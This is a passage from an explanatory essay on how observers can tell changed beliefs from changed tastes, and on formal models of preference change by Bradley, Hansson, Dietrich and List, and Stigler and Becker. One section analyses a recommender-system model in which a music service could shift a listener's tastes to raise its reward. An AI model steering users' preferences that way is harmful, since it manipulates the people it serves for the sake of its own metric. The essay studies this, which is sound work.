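| Probability that A is good | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of a good A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected value of A | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| A, or B (worth 6)? | B | A | A |
| A guaranteed good A, or C (worth 12)? | C | C | A |

The choice between A and B is the same in both September columns. More such choices won't help, whatever sure thing the observer puts in B's place, because A is worth 8 in both. The last row removes the doubt about A's quality. A guaranteed good A is worth 10 to the viewer if only her belief has changed, so she still prefers film C, which is surely worth 12. If her taste has changed, a good A is worth 20 and she takes it. (The observer needs to have offered the same choice in March, or have some other reason to think that she would have picked C.)

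The test can miss a change of taste. Suppose the probability that A is good rose to 0.75 and the value of a good A rose to 11. A is then worth 8.25, so she chooses it over B, but she still chooses C over a guaranteed good A, and the observer wrongly concludes that her taste stayed the same. Offering the guaranteed good A against several films worth between 10 and 20 would locate its value more closely. The test also doesn't show that her belief stayed the same. If the probability is now 0.5 and the value 16, both have changed, and she chooses A over B and a guaranteed good A over C.

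This inference assumes that B and C kept their values, just as the listener's choices between music and silence showed how her desires for music had changed only if her desire for silence had not. If C fell from 12 to 9 because the viewer had tired of its director, she would choose a guaranteed good A worth 10 over C, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she had acquired a taste for A. These choices also cannot distinguish a doubling of a good A's value from a halving of both B's and C's. If a bad A is worth 0, values of 20, 6 and 12 for a good A, B and C have the same ratios as 10, 3 and 6, so they give the same choice in every gamble. To conclude that the value of A changed, the observer needs further evidence about B and C, such as how the viewer ranks them against other films.

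Savage's separation also depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. Suppose that a good horror film has a utility of 10 for the viewer in company and 2 alone, and that the observer records the outcome as "sees a good horror film". When she learns that her friend can't come, the utility of that outcome drops from 10 to 2, so a change of belief looks like a change of taste. Savage's remedy was to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything the person cares about, so that their value no longer depends on the state of the world. "Sees a good horror film alone" has a utility of 2 both before and after she hears about her friend. In practice, nobody can include every detail that matters to the person.

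### Why one desirability function is not enough

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, beliefs and desires are both attitudes to propositions, such as "I watch A" or "A is good". Each proposition has a probability and a desirability, and its desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. As in ordinary thought, but unlike in Savage's theory, the viewer can want A to be good whether or not she plans to see it.

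The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. "I watch A" could be true with a good A or a bad one, so its desirability in March is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. In September it is 8, whether her belief or her taste has changed. In Savage's theory, the utilities of outcomes are independent of her beliefs by design. Jeffrey uses one desirability function for everything and does not mark any desirabilities as independent of belief.

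One way to add the distinction is to look at propositions so specific that they could be true in only one way. Philosophers call these possible worlds. There is nothing to average over in a single world, so probabilities don't affect its desirability. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, calls the desirabilities of worlds the person's *basic values*. If V(w) is the basic value of world w, then for any proposition X,

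Des(X) = Σ V(w) × P(w | X),

where P(w | X) is the probability of w given X and the sum runs over all the worlds. A change of belief alters the P terms and a change of taste alters the V terms.

Strohmaier and Messerli report Bradley's condition that fundamental preferences stay the same if a person ranks worlds by desirability in the same way before and after the change. The lottery case meets this condition because the man's ranking of the worlds in which he wins has not changed. Anyone who claims that every case meets it denies that fundamental preferences ever change, as the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker did in 1977.

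The condition concerns only the order of the worlds, so it doesn't detect some changes of taste. Suppose that the viewer gives A a steady 0.6 probability of being good, and that the value of a good A rises from 9 to 11. A's expected value then rises from 5.4 to 6.6 and overtakes B's. Her preference between A and B has reversed, though she has no new information and still ranks the four outcomes in the same order: C, a good A, B, a bad A. Strohmaier and Messerli hold that a derived preference changes only when information or a fundamental preference does. This is true only if a change in *how strongly* she prefers one outcome to another counts as a change in her fundamental preferences.

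People probably also don't have attitudes to whole worlds, because there are far too many of them. Strohmaier and Messerli therefore look for fundamental preferences among the coarser ones that people actually have, such as a preference for one kind of film over another. They consider an objection about what happens when someone's options are redescribed to her in finer detail. If her preferences change, they can hardly have been fundamental, and if they don't, it seems that she derived them from finer preferences all along. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that redescription may well change real people's fundamental preferences, and that a person who forms finer preferences to fit her old ones did not have the finer ones before. This answer is reasonable, but it raises a problem for an observer who asks the viewer to consider each possible outcome of watching A, because the questions might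 change the preferences they are meant to measure.

### What learning alone should do

If basic values stay fixed, a person's new preferences follow from her old ones and what she has learned. Jeffrey (1977), in *A note on the kinematics of preference*, addressed how preferences move when beliefs do, and Schwarz, who credits him, sets out the derivation. When someone learns E, her probability for each world becomes what it previously was given E. Putting these new probabilities into the formula above gives

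Des-after-E(X) = Σ V(w) × P(w | X and E) = Des(X and E).

After a person learns E, X is as desirable to her as "X and E" was before. So she should then prefer X to Y exactly when she already preferred "X and E" to "Y and E".

Let E be the news that a critic the viewer trusts has praised A, and suppose that in March she thinks A is 0.8 likely to be good if the critic praises it. Her March desirability for "I watch A, and the critic has praised it" is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, and for "I watch B, and the critic has praised A" it is still 6. If the critic praises A in the summer and she picks A in September, her choice follows from her March attitudes. If she also chooses a guaranteed good A over C, the praise doesn't explain that choice, because in March she preferred C to a guaranteed good A, and the praise gives her no further evidence about A's quality when it is already guaranteed.

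The rule assumes that basic values stay fixed, so it describes only the effect of learning that leaves them unchanged. In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Bradley distinguishes the attitude that a person would acquire on learning something from her present attitude on the supposition that it is true. The outgoing woman, asked beforehand, might sincerely say that she would still want company if she were bereaved. She would be right about how she valued company in that situation when asked, but wrong about what she would want once bereaved. Bradley has since developed updating rules that let basic values change as well.

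An observer who compares desirabilities over time must also use the same scale. Jeffrey set the desirability of a certain truth at zero, since it can't be news. Suppose "I watch a good A" has desirability 10, and the viewer then becomes certain that it is true. If the scale keeps her basic values fixed, its desirability is still 10. If the scale sets certain truths at zero, its desirability drops to 0, though she wants to see the film as much as ever. Schwarz shows that a scale can't follow both conventions after she learns good or bad news, and compares choosing between them to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Setting certain truths at zero subtracts the same amount from every option, so once the critic has praised A, the gap of 2 between A at 8 and B at 6 would still be 2. The observer can therefore compare gaps and rankings across March and September, but can compare raw numbers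 only if they have the same zero.

### Asking what people believe

The most direct way to find out whether the viewer's belief has changed is to ask her how likely A is to be good. If B is still worth 6 to her, and in September she answers 0.4 but picks A over B, a good A must be worth more than 15, because 0.4 × 15 = 6. It was worth 10 in March, so her taste has changed. If she answers 0.8, a good A need only be worth more than 7.5. Her old taste is enough to explain her choice, though her taste may also have changed.

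Charles Manski made the general case for this method in *Measuring Expectations* (2004). He pointed out that many combinations of preferences and expectations can fit the same choices, and that economists usually dealt with this by assuming what people expected. He recommended asking people for their expectations as probabilities instead. In the surveys he reviewed, most people were willing to answer in percentages, and their answers were informative. But people round their answers, often to the nearest five or ten, and sometimes say 50 per cent only because they have no idea.

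Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had people play fourteen simple games and state what they expected their opponents to do (*Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, 2008). In almost half of the games, on average, players failed to choose the action that would have paid them most if their stated beliefs were right. So people may not act on the beliefs they state. An observer who assumed they did would have to explain the mismatch by attributing odd tastes to the players.

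Researchers often pay people for accurate answers, using a formula that should make honest answers earn the most. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a leading formula in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Participants who received clear information about the payments reported less truthfully, and their false reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

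That kind of error can make it look as if a viewer's taste has changed when it hasn't. Suppose that her belief that A is good really rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but she reports 0.45 and then 0.65, each halfway between her belief and 0.5. Suppose also that the observer has established from prices that A is worth 4 to her in March and 8 in September. Dividing by the reported probabilities, he calculates that a good A was worth about 8.9 to her in March and 12.3 in September. He would conclude that she had come to want a good A considerably more, although it was worth 10 to her throughout. Wishful thinking would produce the opposite mistake. If wanting to see A more makes her more confident that it is good, some of the effect of her new taste will appear in her answers as a change of belief.

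### Equalising information or removing the uncertainty

The observer can try to make the viewer's beliefs the same on both occasions instead of measuring them, for example by showing her the same reviews before each choice. Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar used information in a related way in *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2015). They asked students at New York University what they expected to earn with different degrees and how likely they were to choose each. They then told the students what people with those degrees actually earned, and asked again. Expected earnings affected the students' choices, but differences in taste mattered more. Wiswall and Zafar could isolate the effect of belief because they assumed that a student's taste for a subject stayed the same during a short survey. The observer can't assume this about the viewer, because the question is whether her taste changed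 between March and September.

People given the same information may still believe different things. The viewer may trust the critic in September but not in March. She can't forget what she learned over the summer, so the observer would have had to give her that information in March, before anyone knew that it would matter. Information can also change tastes, as the letter did. An essay on why A is a good film may teach her to enjoy films of that kind, and then equalising information would cause the change that the observer meant to test for.

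Guaranteeing that A is good lets the observer avoid asking about her beliefs, but only if she believes the guarantee. If her taste has changed and a good A is now worth 20 to her, she will still pick C, which is worth 12, when she thinks the guarantee is less than 60% likely to be true, since 0.6 × 20 = 12. The observer would then miss the change in taste. Letting her watch A before she chooses would settle whether it is good, but she might not want to see it twice, or might acquire a taste for such films by watching one. A music service can do this more easily because it can play the listener a minute of each song just before she picks, though hearing a song can also make her like it more.

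The guarantee also controls only for beliefs about what it covers. The viewer might take a good A over C in September because she has learned that her new colleagues all talk about films like A. Her fundamental preference would then be to get on with them, and she might have had it for years. The observer can ask about this, or offer the films on condition that she tells nobody what she watched. But he can control only for beliefs he has thought of, so he can claim only that either her taste changed or she acquired a relevant belief he did not consider. The second possibility is easier to dismiss for a choice between two unfamiliar songs played in private than for a choice of career.

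## Describing the change in a formal model

A shopper prefers mustard brand A to B and B to C (A ≻ B ≻ C). Then she tires of A and comes to prefer C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to show that a single new preference doesn't fix a new ranking. To avoid a cycle, she must also give up A ≻ B or B ≻ C (or both), and the new preference doesn't determine which.

A formal model of preference change takes a person's old preferences and an input, and returns new preferences. The input may be one new comparison, a shift in belief, a shift in how much she wants something, or an action by someone else. Each model also treats part of her mind as fixed, so an observer who uses the model can't describe a change in that part. If the model contains only rankings, for instance, the observer can't describe a change in how strongly she prefers A to B.

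### Rankings and the rule of least change

Sven Ove Hansson has developed a model of changing rankings since 1995. It borrows its method from the AGM model of belief change, whose name comes from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. There, someone accepts a new belief and gives up no more of her old ones than consistency requires. Hansson applies the same idea to preferences, with four operations:

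- Revision adds a preference, such as C ≻ A.
- Contraction removes a preference without putting its opposite in its place. The shopper may stop preferring A to C without coming to prefer C.
- Addition brings in a new alternative, as when the shop starts to stock brand D.
- Subtraction takes an alternative away.

Contraction, like revision, can require changes to other preferences. The shopper can't drop A ≻ C while keeping both A ≻ B and B ≻ C, because together they imply A ≻ C.

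To describe someone who is undecided, Hansson uses a set of rankings, and she holds a preference only if every ranking in the set contains it. If the shopper's set contains A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B, she prefers A to B, but she has no preference between C and either of the others. A set can also record a half-formed opinion. With A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A in it, she likes one of A and C better than B, but the set doesn't settle which. (She may have tried both last year and forgotten which was the good one.)

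The set of rankings doesn't show why she is undecided. The Encyclopedia distinguishes a missing preference that a person could discover by observation or reflection, one that she could settle in several ways, and one that she can't settle at all. An observer would like to know which of these applies, because only in the first case would her later answer reveal a preference she already had.

When the shopper revises her ranking to include C ≻ A, three rankings without ties are possible:

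| New ranking | What moved | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A ≻ B | only C | A and C, B and C |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | only A | A and C, A and B |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | A and C | all three |

Under Hansson's rule of least change, she should choose a ranking as similar as possible to her old one. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, calculates the three candidates' distances from the old ranking as 4, 4 and 6. Each reversal counts as 2 because it removes one comparison and adds its opposite. The rule therefore excludes C ≻ B ≻ A but leaves the other two tied.

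Hansson breaks such ties with a priority index, a list of alternatives that the person is readier to move. The rule first protects comparisons between alternatives that are not on the list. With C on it, the rule protects A ≻ B and gives C ≻ A ≻ B. With A on it, the rule protects B ≻ C and gives B ≻ C ≻ A. Listing only B leaves the tie in place, because the only comparison between unlisted brands is the one between A and C, which has to change anyway. (Grüne-Yanoff's prose calls the listed preferences the last to change, but the accompanying procedure gives priority to keeping the unlisted ones.)

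The index has to come from outside the ranking. An observer would need to know that the shopper had gone off A rather than come round to C, and if he knew that, he would hardly need the rule. Without an index, the ties multiply. Grüne-Yanoff imagines a lunch menu with 23 items and a regular customer whose preference between two of them has changed. If those two were her favourite and her least favourite, at least 22 of the menu's 253 pairs must reverse, and 22 different rankings achieve that minimum. (The two dishes can sit side by side, in their new order, anywhere among the other 21.)

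Grüne-Yanoff defends least change as a rule for rational people. Revising one's preferences takes effort. Old preferences may preserve the results of reasoning that one has forgotten, and they support long-term plans and a sense of who one is. These are good reasons to avoid needless changes, but they are not evidence that people do avoid them. An observer who uses the rule to infer where B now ranks is assuming something he could have tested by offering the shopper a choice between B and C.

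The rule can also rule out the right answer. Suppose A is the hottest mustard, B is milder and C is the mildest, and the shopper used to like heat. If she comes to like mildness instead, that single change of taste reverses every pair, and her new ranking is C ≻ B ≻ A.

Grüne-Yanoff accepts that similarity between alternatives can justify a larger change, but the example doesn't quite show this. Restaurants A and B both have a Pakistani chef, so a diner who comes to prefer C to A may have reason to prefer C to B as well. Grüne-Yanoff takes this to support C ≻ B ≻ A. But C ≻ A ≻ B also puts C above both A and B, and reverses only two pairs, so the similarity merely breaks the tie.

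Later work keeps the idea of least change. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner adjust a ranking to fit an input from an authoritative source, giving up no more information than necessary. The input prevails because the source has authority, and Hansson's revision likewise always accepts the new preference. So neither model is suited to explaining why one shopper turns against A after a bad jar while another has the same bad jar and still prefers A.

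### Numbers that respond to belief and taste

*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) represents a person's attitudes by Jeffrey's two functions, probability p and desirability v, which become q and w after the change. The input is a shift in her attitudes across a partition, a list of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, of which exactly one is true. The equations then give her new attitudes to all other propositions.

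Here is a small case. A friend is taking the listener to a gig and won't say where. It will be at the Anchor or the Bell, which she thinks equally likely, and the music will be folk or metal. The Anchor mostly books metal, so she gives metal a probability of 0.8 if the gig is there and 0.2 if it is at the Bell. She likes folk better than metal and the Anchor better than the Bell:

| | Anchor | Bell |
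|---|---|---|
| Folk | 6 | 4 |
| Metal | 2 | 0 |

The desirability of "it's at the Anchor" is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, and that of "it's at the Bell" is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2. She likes the Anchor better as a venue but hopes for the Bell, because the Bell probably means folk. By the same method, the desirability of "it's folk" is 4.4 and that of "it's metal" is 1.6.

Suppose she now learns for certain that the music is metal. Classical conditioning, which is Bradley's version of Jeffrey's rule for learning, is

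q(X) = p(X | A)

w(X) = v(X and A) − v(A) + v(T)

where A is what she has learned and T is a logical truth. The last two terms only set the scale, so that T keeps its old desirability, which in this case is 3, the average over all four outcomes. The Anchor is now worth 2 − 1.6 + 3 = 3.4 and the Bell 0 − 1.6 + 3 = 1.4, so she hopes for the Anchor.

People often get evidence that falls short of certainty. If the friend only drops a hint, raising the probability of metal from 0.5 to 0.8, the listener can update her beliefs by Jeffrey conditioning, which Bradley extends to desirability:

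q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k

where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ) − v(T), and each sum runs over the partition, here folk and metal. Bradley describes k as the amount by which the world has turned out better or worse than the person expected. It is −0.84 here, since the hint was bad news. Metal is now about 94% likely if the gig is at the Anchor and 50% likely if it is at the Bell. The Anchor comes to about 3.1 and the Bell to 2.8.

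Her tastes have stayed the same so far. *Generalised conditioning* also lets the desirabilities of the Aᵢ change for reasons other than belief:

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

The rule for q is the same as in Jeffrey conditioning. If her beliefs haven't changed at all, the formula for w reduces to one that Grüne-Yanoff derives for pure changes of taste:

w(X) = v(X) + Σ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

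If metal rises by 1 and folk falls by 1, the Anchor is worth 2.8 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.4, and the Bell is worth 3.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = 2.6.

| News | Before | Certain of metal | Metal 80% likely | Taste changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's folk | 4.4 | ruled out | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| It's metal | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| It's at the Anchor | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| It's at the Bell | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

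She ends up hoping for the Anchor in all three cases. The last two differ in the gap between folk and metal, which stays at 2.8 when the hint changes her beliefs but shrinks to 0.8 when her taste changes. The change of taste reverses her preference between the venues without changing her ranking of the music.

The probability-weighted average of the desirabilities in a partition must equal v(T), which Bradley's rules keep fixed, so the desirability of folk had to fall when that of metal rose. To describe the listener as wanting both kinds of music more, the observer would have to add something else to the partition, such as an evening of silence, whose desirability could fall instead.

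Some news directly changes only how likely one thing is if another is true, and leaves the listener's tastes as they were. Bradley once learned that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb an intruder. This raised his probability of an attack *if* there were young in the nest, but gave him no reason to think young more likely. Similarly, the listener might learn that the Anchor has switched to booking folk four nights in five. The venues are still equally likely, but the Anchor is now worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 on her old scale instead of 2.8. Bradley calls the rule for such cases Adams conditioning. To describe this change, an observer has to divide the possibilities into folk at the Anchor, metal at the Anchor, and the Bell, because a division into just folk and metal is too coarse.

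### What Bradley's model holds fixed

Generalised conditioning requires the person's preferences on the supposition that Aᵢ is true to be the same before and after the change, a condition Bradley calls rigidity. The listener meets this condition. Supposing that the music is metal, she prefers the Anchor by 2 both before and after her taste changes (2 against 0, then 3 against 1). Bradley proves that if preferences satisfy rigidity and the usual axioms of Jeffrey's theory, with no upper or lower limit on desirability, generalised conditioning can represent the change.

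Rigidity can fail when the way a person learns something gives them new attitudes that don't follow from what they learned. In Bradley's examples, someone learns about the consequences of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, or discovers a snake in the house by standing on it. If the listener has a miserable night at the Anchor, she may come to prefer the Bell for metal as well as for folk. The observer could still describe this change by using all four combinations of music and venue as his partition and assigning each a new desirability.

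But that flexibility makes the model less informative. Grüne-Yanoff reports a result of Bradley's that, for any attitudes before and after a change, some partition makes the change a case of generalised conditioning. An observer who chooses the partition afterwards can therefore fit the model to any change. The model can be tested only if the observer says beforehand which propositions the change started from, and therefore which conditional preferences should have stayed the same. If the apparent counterexamples to rigidity are real, Bradley would read his theorem as describing where generalised conditioning applies, not as a proof that people should always use it.

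A single pair of functions gives every proposition a desirability, so it can't describe someone who neither prefers one of two propositions nor is indifferent between them. Bradley represents such a person by a set of pairs, much as Hansson uses a set of rankings. When she makes up her mind, the set shrinks to the pairs that agree with her decision. In *Preference Kinematics* (2009), Bradley also uses the model to explain how people gain and lose preferences. Bradley's later work covers people who become aware of new possibilities. They keep their old attitudes, but these are now conditional on the possibilities they already knew about.

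### Starting from a single reversed preference

Bradley's equations don't solve the mustard problem. If the partition is A, B and C, and X is one of those brands, the formula for a pure change of taste only restates X's new desirability. The observer has to supply the brands' new desirabilities himself, and these already determine B's position.

Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the model is unrealistic because people often begin by reversing one comparison and then ask what follows, and that it leaves out the step from that comparison to a new ranking. A further complaint is that the model neglects information in the person's old preferences, including how similar each possible new ranking is to the old one and which comparisons she had never made.

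Missing comparisons can affect which preferences a person must later give up. Suppose two diners both prefer A to B and B to C. The first has never compared A with C, while the second prefers A. Both then come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The first diner can hold both new preferences together. The second still prefers A to C, which would complete a cycle, so she must drop either that preference or her preference for C over B. A set of desirability functions can't represent the initial difference between the diners, because every function that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Hansson's model can, if it rules out cycles without requiring full transitivity.

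Grüne-Yanoff also considers adding a measure of similarity to Bradley's model, and finds that the obvious measures can mislead. One counts how many options get a new desirability. If someone with the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D moves A to the bottom, this measure counts one change, though three pairs are reversed. Another adds up how much each option's desirability changes. If the mustards start at 3, 2 and 1, and the new ranking uses the same three numbers, all three solutions have a total change of 4, including the one that reverses every pair.

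That last result depends on spacing the numbers out again after the change. If B and C keep their values of 2 and 1 while A falls to 0, the total movement is 3, compared with 4 for reversing the whole ranking by exchanging the values of A and C. So the measure can match the result of counting pairs, depending on how the observer sets the scale. This is a weak defence of the measure, but it suggests that the problem lies partly in comparing scales over time.

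Grüne-Yanoff concedes that the comparison covers only changes that start with a single preference and involve no change of belief, whereas Bradley designed his model for richer inputs. Grüne-Yanoff also concedes that Hansson's model has trouble with preferences that people hold as means to something else, and that it doesn't contain degrees of belief or desire. Those degrees could settle the mustard problem. If C has risen from 1 to 3.5 while A and B stayed at 3 and 2, the new ranking is C ≻ A ≻ B, and no rule for breaking ties is needed.

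Whether it is a fault that Bradley says nothing about B depends on what the model is for. The model doesn't help a customer who wants advice on making 253 preferences consistent. But an observer who wants to know where she now ranks B may be better off without that advice, because a rule that supplies the answer could hide the fact that he never checked.

### Changes in what motivates someone

Neither Hansson nor Bradley explains why the shopper came to like A less, but Dietrich and List's reason-based model offers an explanation. Every option has properties, only some of which motivate a given person at a given time. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. She prefers one option to another when its set of motivating properties ranks higher. Her preferences change when different properties begin to motivate her, but the weighing relation stays the same.

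Suppose mustard A is hot, B is cheap and C is organic, and the weighing relation ranks organic above hot, hot above cheap, and cheap above having no motivating property.

| What motivates the shopper | Ranking |
|---|---|
| heat and price | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| heat, price and being organic | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| price and being organic | C ≻ B ≻ A |

If the shopper starts to care about organic food, C moves to the top and nothing else changes. If she also stops caring about heat, the whole ranking reverses. Hansson's rule would exclude that reversal, but in this model it comes from an intelligible change in two of her motives. The model also ranks a new brand with these properties as soon as she meets it. For example, a hot mustard at a higher price would rank level with A.

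The fixed weighing relation limits which changes are possible. With these properties and weights, the shopper can never reach B ≻ C ≻ A, the other ranking that Hansson's rule allows. For C to rank above A, being organic must motivate her, but then C ranks above B as well. She could reach that ranking only if she came to weigh price above being organic, and the model does not describe how that would happen. Yet people seem able to change in this way, since a person can care about both money and the environment all her life but come to give more weight to one of them.

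It is also unclear how deep the change goes. The weighing relation looks much like a preference over sets of properties. If it is one, the shopper's preferences among mustards are derived from it, and her fundamental preferences haven't changed. In the model, her new ranking would then come from a shift in what she attends to or cares about. This may be the right account of many changes, but an observer needs evidence for it beyond the ranking, because he could list properties after the fact until they fitted whatever she did. A better test would be to ask her beforehand what matters to her, then see whether her answers predict her choices among unfamiliar mustards.

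### News, suggestions and commands

Dynamic preference logic describes a change in preference by the event that causes it. In Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu's 2007 version, a person ranks possible situations. An announcement removes the situations it rules out and keeps the rest in the same order. Other events reorder the situations without removing any.

A listener ranks four evenings from best to worst: live metal, recorded metal, live folk, recorded folk. Someone suggests that she favour live music. Van Benthem and Liu's operation for a suggestion deletes every comparison that puts an evening without the suggested feature above an evening with it. Here it deletes only her preference for recorded metal over live folk. She still ranks live metal first and recorded folk last, but she no longer ranks the middle two against each other.

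A stronger operation acts more like a command that she obeys wholeheartedly. It ranks every live evening above every recorded one and keeps the old order within each group, so her new order, from best to worst, is live metal, live folk, recorded metal, recorded folk. The command reverses a preference that the suggestion only removes.

This separates learning from a change in preference more sharply than Hansson's model does, and it makes the form of the influence part of the description. It also assumes that the influence succeeds. A real listener may ignore a suggestion, or react against a command by avoiding live music. The logic shows what follows if she accepts the suggestion in a certain way, but an observer would still have to find out whether she did. Because the ranking has no degrees, the logic also can't represent a suggestion that makes her only slightly keener on live music.

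### When an AI system can change the preferences it serves

In these models, the influence on a person comes from outside and has no aim of its own. A recommender system, however, can choose its actions partly for their effects on her. Engineers often describe such a system's task with a reward function, which scores each outcome, and usually assume that this function stays the same. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a model in which the person's reward function is part of the state that the system acts on. Each action produces a reward and leads to a new state, in which she may have a different reward function.

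In a simplified example, a music service plays one kind of music each month for three months. The listener starts as a folk fan, who rates folk 6 and metal 4. After a month of metal, she becomes a metal fan, who rates folk 3 and metal 9. A month of folk does not change a folk fan's preferences.

| Scored by | Folk every month | Metal every month |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 |
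| A folk fan's tastes throughout | 18 | 12 |
| A metal fan's tastes throughout | 9 | 27 |

If the service maximises her reward at the time, it will play metal and change her taste. If it maximises reward by the tastes she started with, it will play folk. The model makes the choice between these aims explicit but doesn't settle which serves her better. The first row also adds a folk fan's 4 to a metal fan's 9 as if they were on the same scale, but neither person's ranking justifies that. If the metal fan's scores were 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 9, her choices would be the same, but the total for metal would be 16 and the service would play folk.

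Unlike the mustard models, this one represents a cause that someone could vary. An observer can use the transition rule to calculate what the listener would have wanted if the service had played something else. But the rule that a month of metal makes a metal fan is an assumption of the example, and the observer is trying to find out whether a real listener's taste responds that way.

The following table compares what the models can express. "Cause" means whether the model describes what brought the change about.

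| | Direction | Strength | Gained or lost comparisons | New alternatives | Belief or taste | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansson | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bradley | yes | yes | yes, with sets of functions | yes, in later work | yes | only whether beliefs or desires shifted |
| Dietrich and List | yes | no | no, if the weighing relation is complete | yes, if their properties are known | no, in the basic version | which properties motivate the person, but not why |
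| Van Benthem and Liu | yes | no | yes | no | yes | the kind of event |
| Carroll and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | only if the modeller includes beliefs separately | the system's actions |

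## Knowing what choices alone cannot show

A music service can record every song a listener plays and still be unable to tell whether her preferences have changed. Economists call this an identification problem. Data identify an explanation if, together with stated assumptions, they rule out all the others. The equation x + y = 10 doesn't identify x, and measuring the sum more carefully won't help. To find x, someone has to find out y or assume a value for it.

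Any record of changed choices fits both a changed preference and a stable one. An observer can give a listener a new ranking whenever her choices shift, or he can keep a single ranking and add whatever differed to the description of the options, as with "folk in March" and "folk in September". Both accounts fit because he built them from the record. They can turn out to be wrong only if something limits what he may add.

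### Music, heroin and stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists limit themselves to explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, and treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They accepted that nobody could prove this assumption about tastes directly, and asked economists to judge it by how useful its explanations were.

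Their method separates what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household combines goods with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", such as music appreciation, euphoria or social distinction. Nobody sells these, but each has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time the household needs to produce one more unit. A shadow price can change even if shop prices stay the same.

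The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same pattern without a change of taste. Listening builds skill, which they treat as a kind of capital. A skilled listener gets more appreciation out of an hour, so each unit of appreciation takes her less time and she consumes more appreciation.

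With heroin, the commodity is euphoria. Each use reduces the person's stock of "euphoric capital", so the next dose produces less euphoria. This raises the shadow price of euphoria, so he consumes less of it. Whether he also takes less heroin depends on his demand for euphoria. If that demand is inelastic, meaning that he spends more in total when the price rises, he takes more heroin to make up part of the loss.

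Suppose an hour of metal or a dose of heroin at first yields one unit of what a person wants, and he consumes ten units a month. Practice then doubles the yield from an hour of metal, while use halves the yield from a dose of heroin.

| | Yield of an hour or dose | Units consumed | Hours or doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Metal later, elastic demand | 2 | 30 | 15 |
| Metal later, inelastic demand | 2 | 14 | 7 |
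| Heroin later, elastic demand | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Heroin later, inelastic demand | 0.5 | 8 | 16 |

The heroin user in the last row takes more of the drug and gets less euphoria, though he wants euphoria exactly as he did before. (Someone who foresees all this counts the damage to his future capital as part of the cost of a dose, and may never start.)

Stigler and Becker's account predicts that use grows with experience when demand is elastic for a habit like music, and when it is inelastic for a habit like heroin. A tax should therefore cut use a lot among people hooked on a habit like music, but only a little among people hooked on one like heroin. If heroin users were insensitive to price, however, that would not show that their tastes were stable, because the usual view also predicts it. On that view, addiction makes people insensitive to price, whereas Stigler and Becker hold that insensitivity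 to price leads to addiction.

The listener's case could count against the account. If she played no metal between March and September and still came to prefer it, growing skill at listening to metal couldn't explain the change. If she played it all summer, her record fits both a new skill and a new taste. Part of this disagreement is about what to count as a preference. Franklin and colleagues treat capability as something that changes preferences, whereas Stigler and Becker assume that the preference stays constant while the skill changes. Stigler and Becker can agree that she now prefers metal to folk, because in their account that preference is derived from a more basic one for musical appreciation. They deny only that the basic preference has changed.

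### Fashion and social distinction

Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) gives the example of people who liked jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s and no longer do. The jackets presumably look the same, so it seems that people's taste must have changed. On Stigler and Becker's account, these people wanted social distinction, which comes from recognising early, or at least not late, what others will come to approve. A jacket provides distinction in one decade and none in the next, so demand for it rises and falls while demand for distinction stays the same.

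A person's distinction can be written as R = D + h, where D comes from her social environment and h from her own efforts. Distinction is scarce, so her D falls when other people take up a new fashion. Suppose D falls from 4 to 2, and she raises h from 2 to 3 by buying the new style. She has bought something that did not interest her last year, and her distinction is 5, down from 6 before the fashion began.

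This account also predicts that fashion should concentrate on things that other people can see and that don't last long, so there should be more of it in clothes than in car pistons, and more in furniture than in housing. If the listener plays metal through headphones and tells nobody, a wish for distinction is a poor explanation of her September picks.

*Chunky Shoes* (2013), a later model of fashion, keeps preferences fixed but lets them differ between people. Nonconformists adopt a new style first, its growing popularity attracts people who want to be like them, and conformists adopt it last. Cycles can arise if people also have their own tastes for particular styles. The model supports Stigler and Becker's view that preferences are stable, but it counts against their further claim that no one had explained any significant behaviour by assuming that people's tastes differ.

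### Replies to Stigler and Becker

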